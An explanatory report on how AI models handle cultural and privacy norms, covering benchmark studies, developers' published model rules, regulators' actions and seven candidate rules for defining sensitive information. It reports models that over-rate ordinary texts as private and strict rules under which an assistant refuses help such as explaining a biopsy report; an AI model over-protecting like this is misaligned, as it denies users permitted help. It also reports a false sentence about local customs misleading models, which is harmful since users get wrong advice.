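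For each society and scenario, Eriksson and colleagues asked the model five times to estimate the average rating people there would give, then averaged its answers. They ran GPT-5 first, then registered two predictions and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Two ways to get the differences wrong

A model can misjudge how much societies differ, and it can misjudge which ones are stricter. Suppose people in four societies rate arguing at a party, and three imaginary models estimate the ratings:

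| | Survey | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Society B | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Society C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Society D | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Spread ratio | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first measure compares standard deviations, which describe how far apart the societies are:

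spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates / standard deviation of the survey averages

The second is the correlation between the estimates and the survey. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 when they are unrelated. Model X ranks the societies perfectly but puts them too close together. Model Y gets the size of the differences right but makes society C the strictest when it is really the second most permissive. Model Z makes both mistakes, and the real models resemble it:

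| Model | Spread ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models showed less than half of the real spread between societies, and their correlations with the real pattern were low. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means a model comparing two random societies would pick the more permissive one about 61% of the time. At 0.23, it would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Correcting for random noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

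Within a single society, the models were good at telling which of the 150 scenarios people mind more, as the last column shows. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closer to a society's ratings than were the individual ratings of 82% of the people surveyed there. But a model can do well at this by knowing what most societies have in common, for example that cursing is ruder than reading a newspaper. A developer that tested its assistant on one country at a time could therefore get excellent results in every country and still have a model that barely distinguishes between them.

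Accuracy also depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in attitudes to vulgar behavior, which would give models more text to learn from. If so, models may know more about norms for controversial information, such as caste, than about whether people in a given place mind telling a neighbor what they earn. The study does not show whether most privacy norms are more like the controversial kind or the everyday kind.

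Norms also change, and models seem poor at estimating how. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier for 26 societies that an older survey had covered. When headphones, which have become much more common, were left out, three of the models predicted the direction of change correctly 45% to 50% of the time, while always guessing "more permissive" would have been right 51% of the time. Gemini did better, at 62%. This matters for a subject like cancer in Japan, where most patients now learn their diagnosis but a model's training data may include decades of articles about doctors who hid it.

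The survey didn't use representative samples, and in the average society 70% of respondents were students. That probably doesn't explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with the students' answers only to 0.30.

Eriksson and colleagues didn't test GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, although they used all three to help prepare the manuscript. Newer models may well do better. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, but unlike GPT-5 it didn't reason before answering, so the comparison is little evidence of whether models are improving.

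### Local languages and unnamed countries

The main test used English prompts. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of it in the local languages of 16 societies, which raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. The models also exaggerated the similarities between societies less, but the differences they added weren't always accurate. Claude's spread ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

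Algeria and Saudi Arabia are especially easy to compare because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries' ratings, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. The survey didn't ask about kissing in Saudi Arabia, so the comparison leaves out the behavior the models predict best and may understate their accuracy.

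When the prompt named no society, the answers of three models came closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Depending on the model, survey ratings from between 3 and 23 other societies matched the answers better than Americans' ratings did. The models therefore default to their own picture of American norms, which is partly wrong.

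Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found a similar default in the advice of three smaller models that anyone can download. They used 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped birthday present, where the documented custom is to open it later. When the prompt didn't mention the country, the advice matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries, including the United States and Australia, than for the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

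Naming the country is therefore worthwhile, but a false statement about local customs can undo the benefit. Arif and colleagues added a sentence claiming the opposite of the real custom, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's advice that matched the real custom fell from 58% to 18%. It returned to 58% when the researchers blocked the false sentence from influencing the answer, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge. The share for Qwen 3.5 27B, the largest of the three models, fell less, from 75% to 43%. A personnel manager who falsely wrote "employers here always ask about sect" might change the advice of models like these just as easily. Developers can reduce the problem, since training on examples of false customs raised the share to between 85% and 93%.

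### Noticing a norm that nobody mentions

Users seldom ask about a norm outright. They ask for something like a toast or a travel plan, one detail of which would offend somebody. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such requests for ten countries, using one language for each. In a Turkish example, a user with a larger task in mind mentions throwing away bread, which many people in Turkey consider disrespectful. The test covers 20 such sensitivities per country, each in five requests, and two native speakers from each country helped select them. A model's score is the share of its relevant answers that point out the problem.

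Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 72.7% and GPT-5.4 64.4%, while Grok 4.20 scored 25.4%. The ten widely used models in the test averaged 69.5% for the United States, 38.5% for Turkey and 37.7% for India.

Much of the models' difficulty was in noticing that a request involved something sensitive. When Choi and colleagues asked short, direct questions about the same sensitivities, the ten models' average score rose from 49.9% to 83.2%. Grok scored almost as well as GPT-5.4 on the direct questions (83.9% against 84.9%) but missed most of the same problems in longer requests. The longer requests differ in other ways too, so failure to notice doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of the privacy problems an assistant faces resemble the longer requests. For example, a user might want help with a family newsletter that mentions her brother's diagnosis, without asking whether relatives should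 read about it.

Models built in a particular country scored poorly on that country's customs. Choi and colleagues tested 27 such models, three from each country except the United States. All but two scored below 15%, and eight scored zero. The best, EXAONE from South Korea, scored 30%, compared with Gemini's 89% on the same Korean requests. India's Sarvam-105B scored 7%, compared with Gemini's 63%.

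Local training may still help, since many of the local models are tiny and larger models generally scored higher. But Mistral Large 3, a big model from a French developer that Choi and colleagues classed as global, also detected only 11% of the French problems. A local model as capable as Gemini might do very well, but a government that buys a smaller one hoping it will know local norms will probably be disappointed.

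The language of the request made almost no difference on average. Choi and colleagues compared seven countries and found that requests in the local language worked slightly better for Spain, France and Germany, while English worked slightly better for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. They suggest this is because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English. The models did best on local laws (56.3%) and worst on symbolic taboos such as unlucky numbers and unsuitable gifts (31.5%), perhaps because laws are published, unlike most taboos.

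### Norms that residents dispute

All these tests compare a model's answers with a single answer for each country. *Whose Norms?* examines cases where people disagree about the answer. Each scenario sets a custom against someone's preference. In one, a guest would rather eat while the food is hot than follow the custom of waiting for an Indian host to begin. The researchers tested six fairly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on more than 300,000 variations. They also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about 63 of the scenarios.

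The models differed widely. Mistral 7B chose the preference over the custom in fewer than 1% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in more than a third. GPT-5.4-mini, Llama and Qwen chose the custom more often than people did, while OLMo chose the preference more often than people did. A user's chance of being told to follow the custom may therefore depend more on which company's assistant she uses than on where she lives.

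The models were also poor at recognizing which scenarios divide people. The researchers measured whether a model's answers varied most on the scenarios where people's answers varied most. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest correlation, at only 0.24. An assistant that presented one answer as the local norm would be especially misleading in scenarios involving privacy or offers of help, because people disagreed more about these than about food, greetings and workplace manners.

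Asking the models to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender didn't reliably bring their answers closer to those of real participants. The average gap between how often the model and the participants chose the preference shrank from 18.8 to 14.6 points for Qwen but grew from 9.2 to 12.8 points for DeepSeek.

Norms can also differ between relationships within one country. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 people from eight countries to choose the most suitable reply in 48 short conversations. The Indian participants expected more expressions of gratitude at work than at home, where relatives tend to take help for granted. Although the study accepted a range of replies as correct for each country, the five models tested averaged only 49% for India, compared with 64% for the United States. Those figures are rough, with three people per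 country, but accepting a range seems right for privacy too. A woman may be following local norms both when she tells her sister about a miscarriage and when she expects her manager never to hear of it.

### What is known about privacy itself

There is less evidence about privacy. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) had 13 models and 677 people rate how private various texts are, from 1 to 5. People chose the low ratings most often, while the models' ratings clustered around 3, "somewhat private". An assistant that judged texts this way would tend to over-protect ordinary ones. The models' ratings also matched people's average rating better than individual people's ratings, as one would expect if people disagree about privacy.

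*PrivacyAlign* (2026) concludes that models can't yet reliably judge what is private. It also finds that people disagree, especially about what an assistant should have left out. Showing the judging model several people's opinions of the same scenario made its judgments more consistent. But if those people all came from one country, the model would presumably become more consistent about that country's norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that some privacy tests rely on their authors' own judgment of the norms, as well as on statutes and surveys.

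A privacy version of the 90-society survey would be fairly easy to design. People in each country could rate how appropriate it is for a doctor to tell a patient's son about her cancer, and then how appropriate it is to tell her employer, and models could estimate those ratings. In the Los Angeles interviews about cancer, researchers asked similar questions, but only about medical decisions and in one county.

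### Guessing a user's culture

Language is a weak clue to a user's culture, which matters if a developer has its assistant guess that culture from language or location and adjust what it treats as sensitive. People speak Arabic in both Algiers and Riyadh, and English in both Nairobi and Mumbai. Models also differ in how they respond to a user's language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to three models. When users named their country, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more family-minded advice in the local language than in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly more individualist advice, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference.

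Jeripity Venkata also found that all three models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys suggest, and attributes this to old stereotypes in the training data. That explanation may be right, but the survey measure is debatable, since it combines questions on topics such as religion, divorce and authority, and scores Japan as more individualist than the United States.

Location has similar problems. Many people in Los Angeles have roots elsewhere, and the cancer interviews there showed that knowing those roots wouldn't tell you what a particular patient wants. The guess can also be sensitive information itself. To respect a user's privacy, an assistant might infer her ethnic origin from her surname, for example that she is Korean American, without asking her.

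Even if an assistant guesses the user's norms perfectly, the information may be about someone else. When a recruiter in Paris asks about applicants from Beirut, the assistant can't infer from French customs what privacy the applicants expect.

A model that doesn't know the user's country tends to default to its idea of American norms, much as HealthBench's criteria did in grading the Mumbai chatbot Myna Bolo, so refusing to guess isn't neutral. An assistant can avoid some of these mistakes by using the country for things that governments write down, such as which office issues a certificate or what a passport declaration says. Models are more accurate about written rules than unwritten ones, and users can check the written ones.

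When a norm is unwritten, an assistant usually does better to ask the user than to guess. Suppose a user in Riyadh asks in Arabic for help telling her relatives why her sister missed a wedding, and mentions that the sister has depression. Without knowing how Saudi families treat depression, the assistant can write that the sister was unwell and ask whether the user wants the relatives to know more. If the user isn't sure, she can ask her sister.

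## What developers' rules say and what regulators have required

Whether an assistant asks the user in Riyadh before mentioning her sister's depression depends largely on how its developer trained it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for their models' behavior. None defines sensitive information with a list like the GDPR's, so the model has to supply much of the definition itself. Developers do use lists for memory and advertising, and regulators in several countries have tried to impose their own definitions.

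### OpenAI's privacy rule

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public document that it updates often. Its *Model Release Notes* list versions from September, October and December 2025 and from August 2026, and another followed on 29 October 2026. A definition in the Spec can change much faster than one in a statute. India, for example, took five years to get from a draft privacy law to an Act.

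In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, from "root", which nobody can override in a conversation, through system, developer and user, down to "guideline", which a hint from the user can override. The privacy rule is at root level and requires a model to refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details, even when a website already shows them. OpenAI adds that whether information is private or sensitive "depends in part on context", and gives examples instead of categories. A model should give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one. It should refuse to compile the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's staff.

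The privacy examples mention Toronto, Chicago and Plano, Texas. A Swede might be surprised that a rule could stop an assistant from sharing a phone number that any people-search site displays. The phrase about context would let a model treat Swedish phone numbers differently, but none of the examples shows a norm that differs between countries.

Another root-level rule bans hateful content about protected groups, which OpenAI lists as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." The "etc." very probably covers caste, but a model then has to recognize caste when it comes up. In one of the Spec's examples, an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn, the model should leave out "no white people" but may write "no parents". If a landlord in Chennai asks for "Brahmins only", the request presumably belongs with "no white people". A request for "vegetarians only" looks more like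 "no parents", although it can serve the same purpose as "Brahmins only" in India.

OpenAI also makes an exception for text that the user supplies, which a model may translate, summarize or classify even if it contains private information. Its example is turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. The exception seems to let the personnel manager in Jaipur upload a file with a caste column and have the model sort it by that column. If the file contained only names and the manager asked for them sorted by caste, the model would have to supply the castes itself. The privacy rule should then apply, because OpenAI limits the exception to material drawn from the user's own input, but a model could easily take "classify" to cover both requests.

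The manager's request might fail on other grounds. One of OpenAI's "red-line principles", which cover all uses of its models, rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion". Sorting a thousand applicants to reject the Dalits fits that description fairly well, but the model can apply the principle only if it can tell that this is the purpose.

### The October 2026 version

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the newest version of the Model Spec, which organizes the rules around five values, including minimizing harm and being faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found that the red lines are the same and the levels of authority work in much the same way. But in explaining the purpose of root-level rules, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private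 personal information and violations of "applicable laws". The phrase doesn't specify which laws apply when, for example, an agency in Berlin collects a nurse's documents in Jakarta.

The biggest change for privacy in OpenAI's Model Spec is a new section on context, which covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI now requires "contextual integrity" by name. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The model shouldn't use a fact merely because it is available, and when something is sensitive or unclear, it should state its assumption or ask.

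The model should also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. This would help the German user whose two payslips, one marked "Catholic" and one showing no church tax, imply that she left the Church. The model could still make that inference, but it shouldn't treat her departure as something she told it.

OpenAI also added a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is hard to carry out because models are poor at telling how norms differ between societies. The pregnancy example helps little, since few people anywhere would want a chatbot to announce their pregnancy at work. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they teach a model little about difficult cases. A draft to the user's mother-in-law would be a better test, because some families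 expect her to hear about a pregnancy early and others would be appalled if she did.

OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so ChatGPT may not always follow these rules.

### What a government could change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how far the company will adapt its products for a country. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Localization may affect language or tone, but it can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. It should also mark anything added.

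Under the Spec, localization in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products may never override a rule above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". So a government that passes a law may get something that OpenAI would refuse if the government only asked for it. The table applies the two documents to some possible demands.

| Demand | If the government asks | If a law requires it |
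|---|---|---|
| Use the local language and school curriculum | Yes | Yes |
| Never identify Buraku districts | Only if the privacy rule already covers it | Yes, with a notice to the user |
| Give out private phone numbers that are public locally | No, unless the model decides they aren't private there | Unclear |
| State as fact that Ahmadis are not Muslims | No | Unclear; OpenAI would at least have to mark the statement as added |
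| Help police find and punish members of a sect | No | No |

The third row is unclear because the documents support different answers. Read literally, the exception lets a local law override even the root-level privacy rule. But only OpenAI can write root-level rules, so it would have to build the exception into its own policies first. The exception probably exists mainly for laws that restrict what ChatGPT may show. It would be strange if the exception also let every parliament reduce the privacy of people in other countries.

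The last row is firmer because OpenAI treats persecution and mass surveillance as red lines in every deployment, with no exception for local law. Neither document explains what the company would do if a government insisted. It could go to court or leave the country, though leaving a large market would be expensive.

The promised notices could themselves reveal the information being withheld. Suppose Japanese law required ChatGPT to withhold the locations of Buraku districts, and a user asked about a village she suspected was one. A notice that the answer omits information about "social status" would confirm her suspicion. As with the blank field on the passport form in Lahore, the notice protects people only if it also appears for villages that are not Buraku districts.

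A government could avoid some of these limits by building its own chatbot on OpenAI's models. OpenAI encourages business customers to follow its principles on localization and openness but doesn't require them to. The root-level privacy rule would still apply, but a ministry could change many lower-level defaults without telling its users.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm. The few absolute prohibitions cover things such as weapons of mass destruction, but not privacy. Users get the firmest protection, because a business that deploys Claude can't instruct it to help collect their data illegally or discriminate illegally against them. The people whom users ask about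 have no equivalent guarantee, so the applicants in Jaipur depend on Claude weighing their interests against the manager's.

The constitution also asks Claude to be a presence that people from many traditions could welcome, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It doesn't list sensitive facts or explain what Claude should do when two traditions disagree about whether a fact is sensitive. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules. The two approaches differ less on privacy than this contrast suggests, because OpenAI's rule also has the model decide what is sensitive in context.

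Google's published guidelines for the Gemini app cover subjects such as child safety, violence, harassment and dangerous activities, but have no separate heading for privacy. Google addresses privacy in its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which forbids people to use personal data without legally required consent or to monitor others without their agreement. That policy restricts users and relies on the law to determine when consent is necessary. A recruiter in Paris who asks Gemini about applicants from Beirut would have to work out which country's law applies.

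### Memory and advertising

Developers are more specific about sensitive information when they decide what a product may remember or use to choose advertisements. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. In January 2026, Google let Gemini draw on people's email, photos and search history. It said Gemini would try not to make assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but would discuss them if the user brought them up.

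In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements. It excluded a list of topics, and at first it did not do this in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. The following month, OpenAI announced plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT, starting in the United States. It has shown them in India since August 2026. Google's rules for advertisers are older and apply to the advertising it sells, not to Gemini's answers.

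| Company and use | Examples or topics it names | Caste, tribe or sect? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, memory | Health | None |
| Google, personalization in Gemini | Health | None |
| Meta, advertisements based on AI chats | Religious, political and philosophical views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, trade-union membership | None |
| OpenAI, advertisements in ChatGPT (announcement for the US) | Health, mental health, politics | None |
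| Google, targeting of advertisements | Health, religion, race and ethnicity, sexual orientation and marginalized groups, among others | Caste, as an example of a marginalized group |

Meta's list is almost the same as the one in Article 9 of the GDPR, although Meta wrote it for users in most of the world. Of the rules covered here, only Google's advertising rules mention caste. None of them mention tribe or sect, though a reasonable person would probably count tribe as ethnic origin and sect as religion.

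OpenAI's announcement was about advertisements appearing near sensitive topics, and it gave only examples of those topics. If the company uses the same examples in India, it isn't clear whether caste counts as sensitive. Suppose the student in Patna asks ChatGPT about scholarships for Scheduled Castes. An advertisement for a coaching college might be harmless and even useful. But if she saw one for a matrimonial site for her caste, anybody looking over her shoulder could infer her caste, and she would reasonably wonder what ChatGPT had recorded about her.

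In November 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Meta about 21.6 billion won, partly for collecting information about the religion, political views and same-sex marriages of roughly 980,000 Facebook users without proper consent. Meta had also sorted users into advertising topics, including one about North Korean refugees. No list in the table names these refugees, but a Korean official would understand why they might not want advertisers to find them. Meta had stopped collecting the profile details and destroyed the sensitive topics before the ruling.

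### Japan, South Korea and Italy

Japan provides the best example of a regulator applying its own definition to an assistant. In June 2023 its Personal Information Protection Commission sent OpenAI a notice about information requiring special care, a Japanese legal category that includes creed, medical history and social status. The commission told OpenAI not to collect such information about anyone, whether or not they used ChatGPT, without consent or a legal exception.

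For training data, the commission set out what this meant in practice:

1. Try to keep the information out of what the company collects.
2. Reduce whatever gets through as soon as possible after collection.
3. Delete any that remains, or make the people unidentifiable, before turning the material into a training set.
4. Stop collecting it from particular sites if the person described or the commission asks, unless there is a good reason not to.

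OpenAI also had to explain in Japanese why it used people's data, which is easy to do for Japan alone. The demands about training data are harder to confine to Japan, because people everywhere use models trained on the same material. If OpenAI removed a Japanese patient's medical history from a training set, a user in Brazil would lose access to it too. It's unclear how much OpenAI removed. The commission imposed no fine but warned that it might take further action.

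The notice applied Japan's definition, including its gaps. For example, a statement that a man is of Buraku origin would very probably count as information about his social status, but a list of Buraku villages normally wouldn't.

South Korea has paid particular attention to identity numbers. In July 2023, its commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) for reporting a leak affecting 687 Korean users too late. In March 2024, it published a review of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, which found that developers weren't doing enough to remove resident registration numbers and similar details from web pages before training on them. The commission offered to send the companies the addresses of pages that exposed Koreans' numbers so that they could exclude them. Any exclusions based on this Korean definition would affect the model that everyone uses.

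By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek made changes mainly for Korea. The commission found that DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025. It stopped the transfers, let users keep their prompts out of training and published a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed in April.

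Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about a month. The dispute was mostly about whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, what it told people, and how it kept out young children. It wasn't about which facts are sensitive. But it shows most clearly how far a local order can spread:

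- In Italy, OpenAI asked users to confirm their age.
- Across Europe, it gave people a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
- Worldwide, it introduced a setting that let users keep their conversations out of training, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI may have planned this anyway.

Few people use such settings. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users, of whom only 7% had opted out of training. A right to object also does little to protect the mother in Nanjing, because she doesn't know that her son has uploaded her biopsy report.

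The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while OpenAI appealed, and reportedly annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had already made its changes in 2023, because the Garante could keep ChatGPT out of Italy until the regulator was satisfied.

That threat works only on a company that wants to stay in the country. When the Garante questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but didn't get the kind of changes South Korea got.

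### Whose privacy policy gets its own section

Privacy policies also indicate which countries' rules a developer has considered. Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of these policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI companies up to August 2025. Five of the companies are American, three are Chinese, and there is one each from France, Canada and Israel. They started with 19 companies and dropped those without wide international use or documents in English, so the sample leaves out developers that mainly serve a single country.

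Europe gets the clearest special treatment. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, which Tao and colleagues counted among the versions written for a particular jurisdiction. Other countries are more likely to get a supplement. Anthropic's 2025 policy had extra terms for Canada, Brazil and South Korea, and its health-data policy is for Washington State and other US states with similar laws. These places have active regulators or statutes that require particular disclosures. India has far more users than most of them, but its new privacy law wasn't yet in force.

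Tao and colleagues compared successive versions of developers' policies and found 3,463 edits. The edits clustered in the sections on what the company itself collects and those written for particular countries or audiences. New products and regulators' actions were the main causes, though companies were often slow to respond to regulators. Some companies also reused one another's clauses with small changes, which can easily spread one country's definition to policies elsewhere.

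Special terms for a country don't necessarily change how the assistant behaves there. They mostly describe what the company does with data and what users can demand of it, so a supplement for South Korea wouldn't stop a model from guessing that an applicant came from North Korea.

Some companies have also replaced the names of particular laws with broader phrases such as "applicable law." They then don't have to update the policy whenever a country passes a statute, but the policy becomes harder to use. A woman in Nairobi, for example, can't tell from that phrase whether anyone at the company knows that Kenya's law treats her husband's name as sensitive.

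## Seven ways to choose a definition, tested on the same requests

A developer whose privacy policy says it will follow "applicable law" still has to work out which law applies, and what to do where the law doesn't cover a case. Any rule the developer chooses must handle facts as different as a person's caste, religion, clan, identity number and diagnosis.

Details that look harmless, such as a surname, a home village or a habit of leaving early on Fridays, can reveal any of these. The purpose of a request can also reverse the right answer. The surname Paswan may help a student in Patna get a scholarship or cause her to lose a job. The person who could be harmed most is usually not part of the conversation.

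The requests differ in who already has the information, how much harm exposure could do, and whether law or custom applies. The German tax office already knows which employees pay church tax, so an assistant that reads the code off a payslip tells the state nothing new, but a private employer in Jaipur usually has no record of caste until an assistant makes one. Exposing someone's religion may mildly embarrass a German taxpayer, but it can put a Pakistani Ahmadi in prison. Statutes decide most questions about identity numbers, while custom mostly decides whether a patient or her son hears the diagnosis first. Models are more accurate about written rules than about customs.

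### The rules and their defenders

To compare rules, it helps to fix what protection means. Assume that when a rule protects a fact, the assistant won't reveal it, infer it or pass it on, unless the fact is about the user or the person described has agreed. A developer could then choose among seven rules:

1. The developer's single list: the company writes one list of protected facts and applies it to everybody.
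2. The strictest list anywhere: the assistant protects a fact in every country if any country's law singles it out.
3. The law where the user is: the assistant protects whatever the law at the user's current location protects.
4. The norms of the person described: the assistant protects what that person's own community expects others to guard, wherever the user is.
5. The user's own setting: the assistant protects what the user has marked as sensitive, either directly or through earlier decisions.
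6. Case-by-case judgement: the assistant applies Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to each request.
7. A shared minimum with local additions: a few protections apply everywhere, and local rules may add to them but not reduce them.

Outsiders can test a single list easily, and users in any country can learn what to expect from it. Paul Ohm's defence of sensitive categories is probably the best published case for lists, although he was writing about legislatures, not companies. With the strictest list, nobody loses a protection they would have at home, and the company has only one product to maintain. Microsoft did something similar in 2018 when it gave consumers worldwide the main rights in the GDPR, but it extended one region's law rather than combining every region's. A list that combines them all doesn't seem to have a prominent defender.

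The case for following local law is mostly democratic. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that online borders are valuable because they let people with different values live under different rules. India's parliament surely has a better claim to set rules for Indians than a company in San Francisco does.

But the user's parliament may not represent the person described, who bears the harm if the assistant gets it wrong. The Māori network Te Mana Raraunga defends a version of the fourth rule for whole peoples. It says that data should stay subject to the laws of the nation it came from. Applied to individuals, this would require a recruiter in Paris to respect what applicants in Beirut expect.

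Flemings and colleagues defend letting each user's own setting govern that user's data. In their tests, models given a user's earlier decisions matched that user's preferences significantly better than models given only general privacy norms. Their system remained effective with as few as 20 earlier decisions.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu set out four steps for case-by-case judgement. The analyst describes how the information moves, identifies the established norm, checks whether the movement breaks it and, if so, uses Nissenbaum's ethical evaluation to decide whether the break is legitimate. Case-by-case judgement is the only one of the seven rules designed to treat the student in Patna and the manager in Jaipur differently because of what each wants. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say the result is inconclusive if any of Nissenbaum's five facts is missing, and an assistant seldom knows all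 five.

The American philosopher Charles Ess has defended something close to the shared minimum, which he calls ethical pluralism. He argues that societies can share a norm such as data privacy while interpreting and applying it differently. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its red lines and local versions. To make the rule testable, suppose the minimum consists of three duties. The assistant must not infer a sensitive trait of a named person for somebody else, search for private people's identity numbers, birth dates or home addresses, or pass a sensitive fact to a new recipient unless the person it concerns has agreed.

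### Five requests under seven rules

The table applies the rules to five requests. A manager in Jaipur wants 1,000 applicants sorted by caste. A user in Lahore wants an assistant to fill in a colleague's religion on a passport form. A woman in Tokyo asks whether her grandfather's village is a Buraku district. A user in Chicago wants Karin Lindqvist's Swedish identity number. A son in Nanjing wants help understanding his mother's biopsy report.

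| Rule | Caste (Jaipur) | Religion (Lahore) | Ancestry (Tokyo) | Identity number (Chicago) | Biopsy report (Nanjing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's single list | Sorts | Leaves blank | Answers | Finds it | Refuses |
| Strictest list anywhere | Refuses | Leaves blank | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Law where the user is | Sorts | Fills it in | Unclear | Finds it | Explains |
| Norms of the person described | Probably refuses | Leaves blank | Refuses | Finds it | Probably explains |
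| User's own setting | Sorts | Fills it in | Answers | Finds it | Explains |
| Case-by-case judgement | Refuses, but helps with an audit | Leaves blank | Depends on whether it believes her | Explains how to ask the Tax Agency | Explains |
| Shared minimum with local additions | Refuses | Leaves blank | Refuses, under a Japanese addition | Explains how to ask the Tax Agency | Explains |

Nobody has tested an assistant under all seven rules, so every answer in the table is an inference. The answers for the two lists and for local law follow fairly directly from legal texts. The others depend more on judgement, and another analyst might well answer some differently. For the developer's list, the table uses the EU's special categories, which are nearly identical to Meta's advertising list.

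Under three of the rules, the assistant sorts the applicants in Jaipur by caste, because the EU's list doesn't name caste, India's data protection law has no stricter tier for sensitive data, and the manager doesn't regard caste as sensitive. The answer would change if a developer added caste to its list, as Google did in its rules for advertisers. But somebody has to think of each addition, and few people outside South Korea would think to protect information about who came from North Korea.

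The strictest list covers information that no single law does. EU law covers information that merely reveals a protected fact, but its list doesn't include social status. Japanese law includes social status but leaves out information that only suggests it. An assistant that combined the two would protect the name of a Buraku village, which neither law clearly protects.

This protection has serious drawbacks. The assistant couldn't tell the son in Nanjing what "adenocarcinoma" means in a report he already has. Because Kenya protects relatives' names, the assistant couldn't help anyone in the world address a card to a family without the family's consent. Any government could also add to the list of sensitive information for the whole world. If one country declared its officials' property holdings sensitive, reporters everywhere would lose the assistant's help in investigating them.

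Following the norms of the person described would be fairer to the applicants in Jaipur, but it is circular, because the assistant would first have to guess each applicant's community. The rule can also fail a person whose needs differ from her community's norms. Most Swedes accept that strangers can get their identity numbers, so the assistant would find Karin's, even if she was hiding from a violent ex-husband.

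The user's own setting permits everything in the table because every request concerns somebody else. A developer would make a serious mistake by treating a user's privacy setting as permission to expose other people.

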